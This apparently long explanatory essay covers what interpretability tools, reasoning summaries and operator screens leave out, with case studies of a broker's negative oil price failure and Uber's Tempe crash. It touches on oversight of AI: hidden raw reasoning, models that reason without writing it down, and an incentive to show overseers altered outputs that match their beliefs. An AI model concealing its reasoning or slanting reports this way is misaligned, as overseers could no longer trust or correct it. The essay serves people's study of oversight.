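A reader who sees only the top three texts might label the neuron "interest rates". The two weaker examples suggest that it responds to rates of any kind, and the negative ones suggest that it separates rates from single payments. If w makes "annual" more likely, the neuron makes that word less likely after "flat fee", which a reader couldn't learn from the top three texts.

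Ranking the texts by activation size and ignoring the signs puts three texts about interest and two about fees in the top five. This makes the neuron look more muddled than it is, as if it mixed up two functions, whereas leaving out the negative activations makes it look simpler than it is.

Many researchers study *learned features* instead of neurons. They train a second model to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of parts, only a few of which are active at a time. In the method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature's activation is

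z if z is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where z is the feature's total input. The thresholds keep activations from going below zero, so these pages have no negative examples to hide. The operator has removed them by constraining the fit. One feature might stand for interest rates and another for flat fees, and neither page would show that a single neuron handles both.

On Anthropic's feature pages, Ameisen and colleagues show example texts at several levels of activation, from the strongest down to zero, and list the words that the feature makes more and less likely. Even so, they made "numerous mistakes" when labelling addition features from the example texts. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the error by running the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete test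 exists for a feature about refusing a request, for example.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how convincing a wrong label can be. BERT is an early language model from Google, and the study's "neurons" were the 768 numbers it produces to represent a sentence. The researchers took about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text and, for a given neuron, listed the ten that activated it most.

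For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from online novels described characters taking out objects such as a walkie-talkie or a business card. Anyone who had checked only one collection would have had a clear and confident answer that the other two didn't support.

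Two people then judged lists for 25 neurons without knowing which lists were real. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and 14% of lists of random sentences, but also in 82% of lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The illusion arises partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so they form clusters. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and therefore share a topic. Each collection has its own clusters, so the topic changes with the collection. Unusual sentences are also overrepresented at the far end. In the question-and-answer collection, the 1% of sentences most unlike the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, although the illusion remained when the researchers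 removed them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some stable meanings. Within any one collection, 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested showed a common word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this across all four collections. The study is strong evidence against trusting a short list of top examples from one source. It is weaker evidence that neurons have no clear meaning, because the researchers never listed the sentences with the most negative activations, and because they studied the numbers in BERT's output rather than the MLP neurons that later work examines.

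### Counting each sign separately

For several years, many researchers thought that individual neurons in language models were too muddled to study. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* still assumed that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Separating those patterns and revising each description produced better descriptions than writing one in a single pass. In the autumn, two groups argued that neurons are much clearer than researchers had thought.

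Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

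Some of that difference must come from newer models and better tools, but some comes from what each study counts. If, for example, 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. When those jobs differ, a reader who combines the positive and negative poles would count the neuron as having two jobs, even though each pole has only one.

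The result also depends on how many weak activations a reader includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including those responses makes the neuron's role broader, though perhaps they are still related. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated roles until someone noticed that it often predicts "boat" as the next word. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the words before the token. Many of Cammarata's conclusions therefore depend on someone deciding that two things are related, and that person might see a pattern that isn't there.

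Outside researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's figure could both be right, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

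In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as which texts activate it. They found that the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks muddled if judged only by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

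This neuron adds "John" through its negative activations. In Llama and similar models, an activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that lets the other through or holds it near zero. For the "John" neuron, the gate opens only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, the reverse of its output vector w. A page that lists the words w makes more likely would leave out "John", or put it among the words the neuron discourages. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John either, so someone searching those descriptions for the part of the model that recalls the name would miss this neuron.

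The 1% and 90% figures aren't comparable. An activation can't be positive and negative at once, so a neuron that adds one concept with +w and an unrelated one with −w could still pass the test of never adding two concepts together. An overseer who wants to know everything a neuron can do has to check both positive and negative activations.

Readings of a neuron's output can also leave things out. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a model's internal numbers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings, then filters out words classed as spurious. These changes helped the lens find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a word that looks spurious may occasionally be correct, and a reader who sees only the filtered list can't check whether such a word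 was removed.

### How much the weak activations matter

There is a good case for not displaying weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in selected parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

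That supports a page showing a neuron's extreme activations, as long as it includes both the highest and the lowest. A page with only the highest activations omits one of the two ranges where the neuron matters most.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. The label "interest rates" would be enough to separate mortgage advice from a recipe, even if the neuron also responded to heart rates. In a harder test, the descriptions were used to predict the activation at each token in the strong range. These predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

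Weak activations may also matter more in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, though the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Leaving out weak activations is therefore safer in some models than in others, and a neuron's page would need a measurement from the model it describes.

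### Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

A page about one neuron or feature doesn't explain how a model arrived at an answer. An *attribution graph* tries to do this for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one from learned features that stand in for the MLP layers. Each node is an active feature, a token of the prompt, a possible answer or an error. A link from one node to another has the weight

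link = activation of the first node × strength of its connection to the second

and the links into a feature add up to its total input. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path led from "sport" to the names of several sports. Another led from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which had positive links to "basketball" and negative ones to "football". The graph thus keeps the sign of a link, and a reader can see that one answer lost support while another gained it.

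Even a short prompt can give millions of links, so software removes most of them. It first ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer through all paths. To do this, it replaces the weights with their absolute values, or sets negative ones to zero, and then rescales the links into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of links, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two links, A³ paths of three, and so on.

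The two treatments of negative links can give very different rankings. For a node with links of +6, −5 and +1, using absolute values gives influence shares of 50%, 42% and 8%, while setting negatives to zero gives 86%, 0% and 14%. Absolute values keep inhibitory links in the ranking but ignore cancellation. A feature that raises an answer by 6 along one path and lowers it by 6 along another has no net effect but ranks as highly influential.

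The next table shows how pruning affected the graph for one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that remain in the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

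Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. Their default settings generally reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of links by a factor of about 500.

The paper's simplified diagrams leave out more than its interactive graphs do. The researchers grouped similar features by hand and often dropped parts that were necessary but "boring", such as features that detect a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, so the interactive graph and its score are a better guide to how complete an explanation is.

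### Error nodes and suppressed features

The learned features never reproduce the original model exactly. The graph represents the difference as *error nodes*, which send links to other nodes but receive none, so a reader can't trace where their effect came from. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request, though readers could see that this part was unexplained.

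A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids this kind of error because it doesn't use a second model that could be inaccurate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built such a method after finding that neurons are as sparse as one common type of learned feature. In an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, learned features beat neurons on every measure. That comparison set each neuron to zero when its activation fell below a chosen threshold. With a positive threshold, this also deletes all negative activations, which would put neurons at a disadvantage in any model that makes much use of negative activations.

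Graphs also leave out inactive features, and these omissions are harder to notice. As a result, a graph can show a feature that was partly suppressed but not one that was suppressed completely. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +5 from the rest of the prompt. If a slightly familiar name contributes −2, the total is 3, so the feature appears in the graph with its negative link. If a famous name contributes −7, the total is −2, so the activation is 0 and both the feature and the link are missing from the graph.

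By default, the graphs leave out inactive features. This matters when a model invents an answer, because the cause may be that something switched off a "can't answer" feature that should have stayed on. Researchers found these "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin. They can add an inactive feature to a graph, but only if they already suspect it is involved, and there are tens of millions of features. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which has the same interface as the original papers, likewise computes the effects of active features, error nodes and input tokens.

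The graphs also leave out attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for the token after "(b)" but left out the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. An overseer who sees only published examples could easily get a much better impression, because researchers have little reason to publish uninformative graphs.

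### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Far more people read a model's written reasoning than inspect its neurons. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning and hid the raw text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning. OpenAI didn't want to train the raw reasoning to comply with its content policies, because that would make it less useful for detecting problems such as manipulation, but it also didn't want to show users unfiltered text.

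Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning. It said that summaries were needed only about 5% of the time and that developers who needed the raw text could ask its sales team for access. Google also switched to summaries in its developer tools in May 2025, and said that they organised the raw text into a clearer format with headings and key details.

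The monitoring argument has some merit, because the people who check a model for misconduct need the raw reasoning more than users do. If a company trained the model to make that text please readers, the text might lose its signs of trouble. But hiding it leaves oversight to the company that sells the model. A customer who wants to know whether an agent considered deleting a file has to hope that the summary mentions it. The competitive reason for hiding the text is that a rival could use it to train its own model. That protects the company but doesn't help the customer oversee the model.

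The original reasoning text is also incomplete, so even a perfect summary would leave out steps the model never wrote down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

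### Which omissions a reader can see

Inspection tools and reasoning summaries have to leave things out because no one can read everything. The open model Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons. At one minute per neuron, a person working 40 hours a week would need about three and a half years to look at them all once. An overseer would be no better off with every activation than with none, so someone has to choose what to display.

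Operators can disclose what their tools leave out. *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about Qwen3-8B, shows how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron was pushed up and when it was pushed down. The site states that a language model wrote the labels and that no human has checked them, and it gives the character limit at which it cuts long replies. It also explains that when a strong push produced an incoherent reply, the software tried a weaker one and kept the strongest coherent result, so readers know that there were incoherent replies they aren't seeing.

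Error nodes show how much an attribution graph leaves unexplained, and a completeness score beside the graph would show how much pruning removed. For reasoning summaries, developers can estimate what is missing from their bill. In 2025, Anthropic and Google charged developers for all the reasoning a model wrote, not just the summary, so a developer who was billed for 8,000 tokens of reasoning and received 300 knew roughly how much was missing. People using a chat application didn't have this information.

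Most pages about neurons could show the ten lowest activations next to the ten highest, which would double the reading but cover the two ranges that matter most. Suppressed features are harder to mark, because a notice that millions of features were inactive would be true of every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were switched off. A graph could list these as near misses, though testing every active feature would take much more computing than drawing the graph.

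## Operator screens that did not show a valid reading

Traders and drivers may have only minutes or seconds to act on what a screen shows them, whereas a researcher can go back to a model the next day to check what a neuron's page left out. In April 2020, a US broker's system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, failed to show a negative oil price on its screens while customers were losing money on it. In March 2018, a self-driving test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it killed her, but it didn't alert the person in the driver's seat until 0.2 seconds before impact.

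### The day oil fell below zero

A crude oil futures contract sets a price now for oil that changes hands later. Someone who has agreed to buy holds a *long* position and loses money when the price falls. On 20 April 2020, futures for West Texas Intermediate, the benchmark US crude, traded below zero for the first time, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The May contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel. Prices can be negative because a buyer with nowhere to store the oil may pay someone else to take it.

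The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order against a large online broker, describes what happened to customers there. They held two related contracts that pay out in cash, based on the price of the main one. Prices reached them through a program called Ticker Farm, which treated negative prices for these contracts as errors and rejected them. This had several effects:

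- Customers' screens did not properly display the price once it was below zero. The order doesn't specify what figure they saw instead.
- Customers could not enter an order to buy or sell at a stated negative price.
- They could not enter orders to close their long positions, although some buy orders still went through at negative prices.
- The program that valued accounts never received the negative prices, so it overstated what customers had. It therefore didn't start the automatic sales that the firm normally uses when an account can't cover its losses.

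Suppose a customer had $15,000 in an account and bought a contract for 1,000 barrels at $10 a barrel. If the last price the system accepted was $0.01, the account would appear to hold $5,010. At a true price of −$30, the customer would have lost $40,000 and would owe the broker $25,000.

The firm later discovered a second flaw. Customers must have enough money in their accounts, called *margin*, before they open a position. For one of the two contracts, the firm's usual requirement that day was $8,462.50, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's total value. As the price fell towards zero, so did the requirement, and customers could open more than three times as many contracts as usual. At $2.50 a barrel, for example, a customer needed only $2,500 of margin to buy a 1,000-barrel contract, which would have lost $40,130 by settlement. The cap would have been reasonable if prices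 could never fall below zero, because a buyer could then lose no more than the contract's value.

Interactive Brokers paid 272 customers more than $82.57 million, an average of about $304,000 each. The payments went to customers who held long positions until settlement and had logged in between 2:08 and 2:30 pm Eastern time, while prices were negative. They covered the fall from $0 to −$37.63 but not the earlier fall to zero. The CFTC (2021) filed and settled its charges on 28 September 2021. It ordered restitution of $82.57 million, which the firm had already paid, and a penalty of $1.75 million for failing to supervise its systems properly. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

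The $82.57 million probably overstates what the missing prices cost. A customer who saw −$5 and sold at once would still have lost $5 a barrel below zero, and others might have held on, hoping the price would recover. A better display alone would not have been enough, because a customer who heard the price on television still couldn't sell.

### How an assumption became a limit

A program that receives prices from an exchange needs a way to catch corrupt data, and an obvious check is to reject any price below zero. Before 20 April 2020, that check would never have rejected a valid price for US crude oil futures, so testing it on every past price would have revealed no errors.

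Downstream programs then depend on the same assumption, even if nobody wrote it into them. If the price feed never passes on a negative number, the program that values accounts never receives one, and its developers may never find out how the program would handle it. The margin cap also contained the assumption but didn't mention negative prices, so a search of the code for rules against negative numbers would have missed it.

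Interactive Brokers could have changed its software to accept negative prices, unlike the Census Bureau, whose table-making software couldn't hold a negative count. The CFTC describes a setting that made a type of contract "negative-capable". CME Group, which owns the exchange, had sent notices about negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and in the last one it offered firms a way to test their systems. Interactive Brokers had begun writing and testing the changes but had not switched the setting for oil by 20 April. Two days later, it had fixed enough for customers to see negative prices and enter orders.

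A better check would have compared each price with the ones around it. A single price of −$30 between two trades at $10 is almost certainly an error, but a series of trades at $2, $1, $0 and −$1 almost certainly isn't. The program could have rejected an isolated price but alerted an employee after, say, ten rejections in a row. Prices were negative for 22 minutes before settlement, so an employee might have had time to warn customers, though perhaps not to repair the order system.

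### What the car detected in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a driver to sit in the car, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table summarises the car's data from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

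| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
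| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The car correctly detected that something was there and tracked the woman until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be fully in its path.

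The changing labels helped cause the wrong predictions. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. If a person is 10, 14 and 18 feet from the kerb at one-second intervals, the three positions together show someone crossing the road at 4 feet per second, but one position alone does not show that the person is moving. The software also assigned each type of object a likely goal. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

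While the car was moving, its dashboard tablet showed the driver the route and the car's progress, but not the software's changing labels. Although the labels were wrong, the changes meant that the software could not identify something near the car's path. An overseer who knew this might have watched the road more carefully.

### The driver's part

Records from a video service show that the driver's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

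The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to address *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

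Uber had reason to expect inattentive drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked its in-car camera recordings. About five months before the crash, it also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, which probably made it harder for her to stay alert. This does not excuse her watching television, but Uber was relying on her attention as its main protection in an emergency.

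### Why Uber delayed the response

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required unusually hard or sudden braking. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the driver took over sooner. The driver received no alert when this delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

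Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detected a danger that didn't exist and might make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a real concern, because unnecessary hard braking would make rear-end crashes more likely. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected more to combining the delay with a design that didn't brake when a crash was unavoidable.

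The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay affected the crash. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 0.85 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, but the software limited braking to 0.71 g and could increase it only gradually. Within those limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the looser limits that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. The delay therefore made the crash worse, but the failure to recognise the danger during the previous four seconds mattered more.

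An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well. The driver looked up about 1 second before impact, and her first recorded action came 0.02 seconds before it. If she needed a second to respond to a sound, the alert would have had to come about 2.5 seconds before impact to give her any real chance of stopping. At that moment, the software had labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle moving along the next lane. A useful alert would have had to rely on the software's correct detection of something in the road ahead, without waiting for a correct label.

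The Volvo's own safety system might have given such an alert. In Volvo's simulations, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Uber had switched this system off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

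### What a driver learns from 999 false alarms

Suppose a car gives 20 alerts per shift and only 1 alert in 1,000 is for a real hazard. The driver gets an alert for a real hazard about once every 50 shifts. There is a 61% chance that the first 500 alerts are all false. Most drivers would learn to check the road before braking, and many would eventually stop checking.

Ignoring the alerts would be a bad decision even though it would be correct 99.9% of the time. If responding to a false alert costs $10 in wear and inconvenience, and ignoring a real one causes $10 million of harm, each ignored alert causes $10,000 of harm on average. Drivers don't learn this from experience, because most never see the harm from ignoring a real alert.

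Waiting a second before alerting the driver can make alerts far more believable. If 990 of the 999 false alarms disappear within that second, 1 in 10 of the remaining alerts is real. The driver now gets one alert every five shifts instead of 20 per shift, and has good reason to take it seriously. The driver also loses a second of warning. This matters little if the hazard is still six seconds away, but Uber applied its delay only when the hazard was already so close that gentle braking would not be enough.

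Uber also used one rule to decide when to sound a chime and when to brake hard, although a false chime is a nuisance and false hard braking at 45 mph can cause a crash. A company could sound a quiet tone as soon as the software detects a possible emergency and wait for confirmation only before braking. Drivers would still learn to ignore the tone if 999 in 1,000 were false, so the company would have to measure the false alarm rate and choose a threshold at which drivers keep responding.

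After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so far fewer situations require hard braking. The result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the original speed. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

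Another change gave drivers an alert that should rarely be false. A camera now monitors the driver, and a chime sounds when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The software only has to determine where the driver is looking, not whether a hazard exists. In the three minutes before the Tempe crash, the driver looked down seven times for at least 3 seconds each, so a system like this would probably have sounded several times before the pedestrian appeared.

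### Evidence from control rooms

Nuclear power stations have dealt with implausible readings for decades, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written guidance on displaying them. Its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) cover data quality, the filtering and suppression of alarms, and failing instruments. NRC staff use these guidelines, which aren't binding, to judge designs. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, which the NRC published in December 2025, reviews the evidence for the guidelines on failing instruments. Most of that evidence is considerably older than the review.

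The most realistic study it describes took place in a reactor simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Two professional crews handled simulated accidents in which some readings were missing or wrong. They noticed the bad readings in most but not all scenarios, usually because someone pointed out a suspicious number and the crew compared it with other readings. The crews said they trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when readings were missing. This supports leaving a gap instead of showing a false number, but two crews are too few for firm conclusions.

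Missing information can also make a wrong reading look right. The NRC report illustrates this with a water tank. In the version below, water enters and leaves at 10 litres a minute, so the level is steady, but a faulty sensor shows it rising by 2 litres a minute.

| | Inflow calculated from the other two readings | Inflow measured by its own sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Change in level (false) | +2 | +2 |
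| Outflow | 10 | 10 |
| Displayed inflow | 12 | 10 |
| What the screen suggests | More water is entering than leaving | The readings can't all be right |

The readings on the first screen all agree even though the displayed inflow is wrong, while the second screen shows a contradiction that reveals the fault. Reising and Sanderson tested this idea with a simulated pasteurising plant and four groups of 11 students. Only the group with both a graphical display and a full set of sensors diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. The students had little training and the plant was simple, so professionals might do better. But an operator who adjusts readings to make them agree would remove the clue that the successful group could use.

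Old readings can mislead people in the same way. At one chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating the screens. The staff did not know this, so they kept moving valves while they waited for the numbers to change. They left the valves fully open or fully closed, which made the problem worse and eventually forced an emergency shutdown. A price feed that rejects new prices and leaves the last accepted one on the screen creates the same risk. Showing the time of the last update would at least warn users that the number is old.

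The NRC report recommends checking readings against other sensors or a model of the plant, and marking the suspicious ones. A check can confirm a reading, reject it or be inconclusive, and the guidelines treat rejected and unchecked data separately. Interactive Brokers' filter had no category for data that was neither confirmed nor rejected. The report also recommends distinguishing measured values from calculated ones, but says this is getting harder as digital systems combine more data before displaying it.

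### Four ways to display an implausible value

The table applies four possible rules to a negative oil price and to an object that a car can't identify.

| Rule | Oil price of −$30 | Unidentified object | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the value and flag it | "−$30.00, unusual, not yet confirmed" | "Object ahead, type unknown" | People ignore flags that are usually false |
| Show a range | "Between −$32 and −$28" | "May enter your lane in 2 to 5 seconds" | Takes time to read, and is misleading if the software cuts it off at zero |
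| Show "out of range" | "Price out of range" | "Path unknown" | Hides how extreme the value is |
| Keep a log | −$30 appears only in a file | Labels appear only in a file | Doesn't help anyone who has to act now |

Flagging the value suits the oil price best, because the number was correct and customers needed to know its size. An "out of range" message would have hidden the difference between −$1 and −$30, which is $29,000 on a 1,000-barrel contract. It would still have been much better than an old positive price, because customers would have known to check elsewhere. The message is the best choice for a sensor that has clearly failed, because the sensor's reading contains no useful information and someone might act on it.

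A range works well when there is time to think. It can show that a reading of −3 with a margin of error of 5 is consistent with zero, so nobody needs to clip it. But a driver at 45 mph travels 66 feet every second and can't study a range. A written message wouldn't have helped the driver in Tempe either, because she was looking at her phone. In a car, the operator has to decide when to sound an alert, and the screen matters much less.

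Different people can also have different displays. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) covers control-room screens at Fermilab, a particle accelerator laboratory. It advises designing the main screens for the staff who run the accelerator minute by minute, then giving engineers and physicists their own tools or optional layers. Similarly, a driver could get a single tone while an engineer gets every label and predicted path.

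Logs are useful only if someone reads them. The NTSB could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded its labels and predictions, and Interactive Brokers discovered its margin flaw while reviewing the day's trades, but both reviews came after the harm. Uber could have looked earlier, because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. An engineer who searched the logs for objects whose labels kept changing would have had a good chance of finding the fault before the fatal crash.

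## Experiments on showing people altered outputs

Operators who hide strange outputs often expect people to trust a system less if it displays them. This is reasonable because even a perfectly rational overseer should lose some trust in a system that produces a surprising output. Some experiments have also found that altering an output improves the decisions people make with it. But most of these experiments measured decisions while the system was working, and few measured whether people notice when it fails.

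### Why a surprising report lowers trust

Suppose an overseer thinks claim A is 95% likely to be true. The overseer also thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is good, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is bad, meaning right 50% of the time. The system then reports that A is false.

A good system can give this report by mistake when A is true (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) or correctly when A is false (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), so it does so 14% of the time. A bad system does so 50% of the time. After the report, the chance that the system is good is

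(0.8 × 0.14) / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.112 / 0.212 = 53%

and the chance that A is false is

0.05 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.212 = 0.041 / 0.212 = 19%.

The report lowers the overseer's trust in the system from 80% to 53%, but it still raises their belief that A is false from 5% to 19%. If the overseer had been certain that the system was good, that belief would have risen to 32%.

The next table shows the overseer's trust after each possible report, before and after the truth comes out.

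| | System reports A | System reports not-A |
|---|---|---|
| Truth still unknown | 87% | 53% |
| A turns out to be true | 88% | 44% |
| A turns out to be false | 44% | 88% |

An operator can raise an overseer's trust from 53% to 87% by displaying "A" whenever the system reports not-A, provided the overseer takes reports at face value and never learns the truth. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro analysed this incentive in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers can't observe how accurate a news outlet is, so they think better of an outlet whose reports match what they already believe. Outlets that want to look reliable therefore slant their reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what happened.

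Such evidence helps because a surprising report that proves correct raises trust to 88% in the table. But it doesn't always remove the incentive to alter outputs. If the overseer's 95% confidence in A is well founded, a good system's report of not-A is still wrong 68% of the time, so the operator would gain by displaying "A" even if the truth always came out. If the overseer had started at 80%, the same report would be right 69% of the time, and displaying it unaltered would earn more trust. Part of the problem is the yes-or-no format, since an operator who displays "32% chance that A is false" can pass on the warning without making a claim that is probably wrong.

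### Displaying more confidence than the evidence supports

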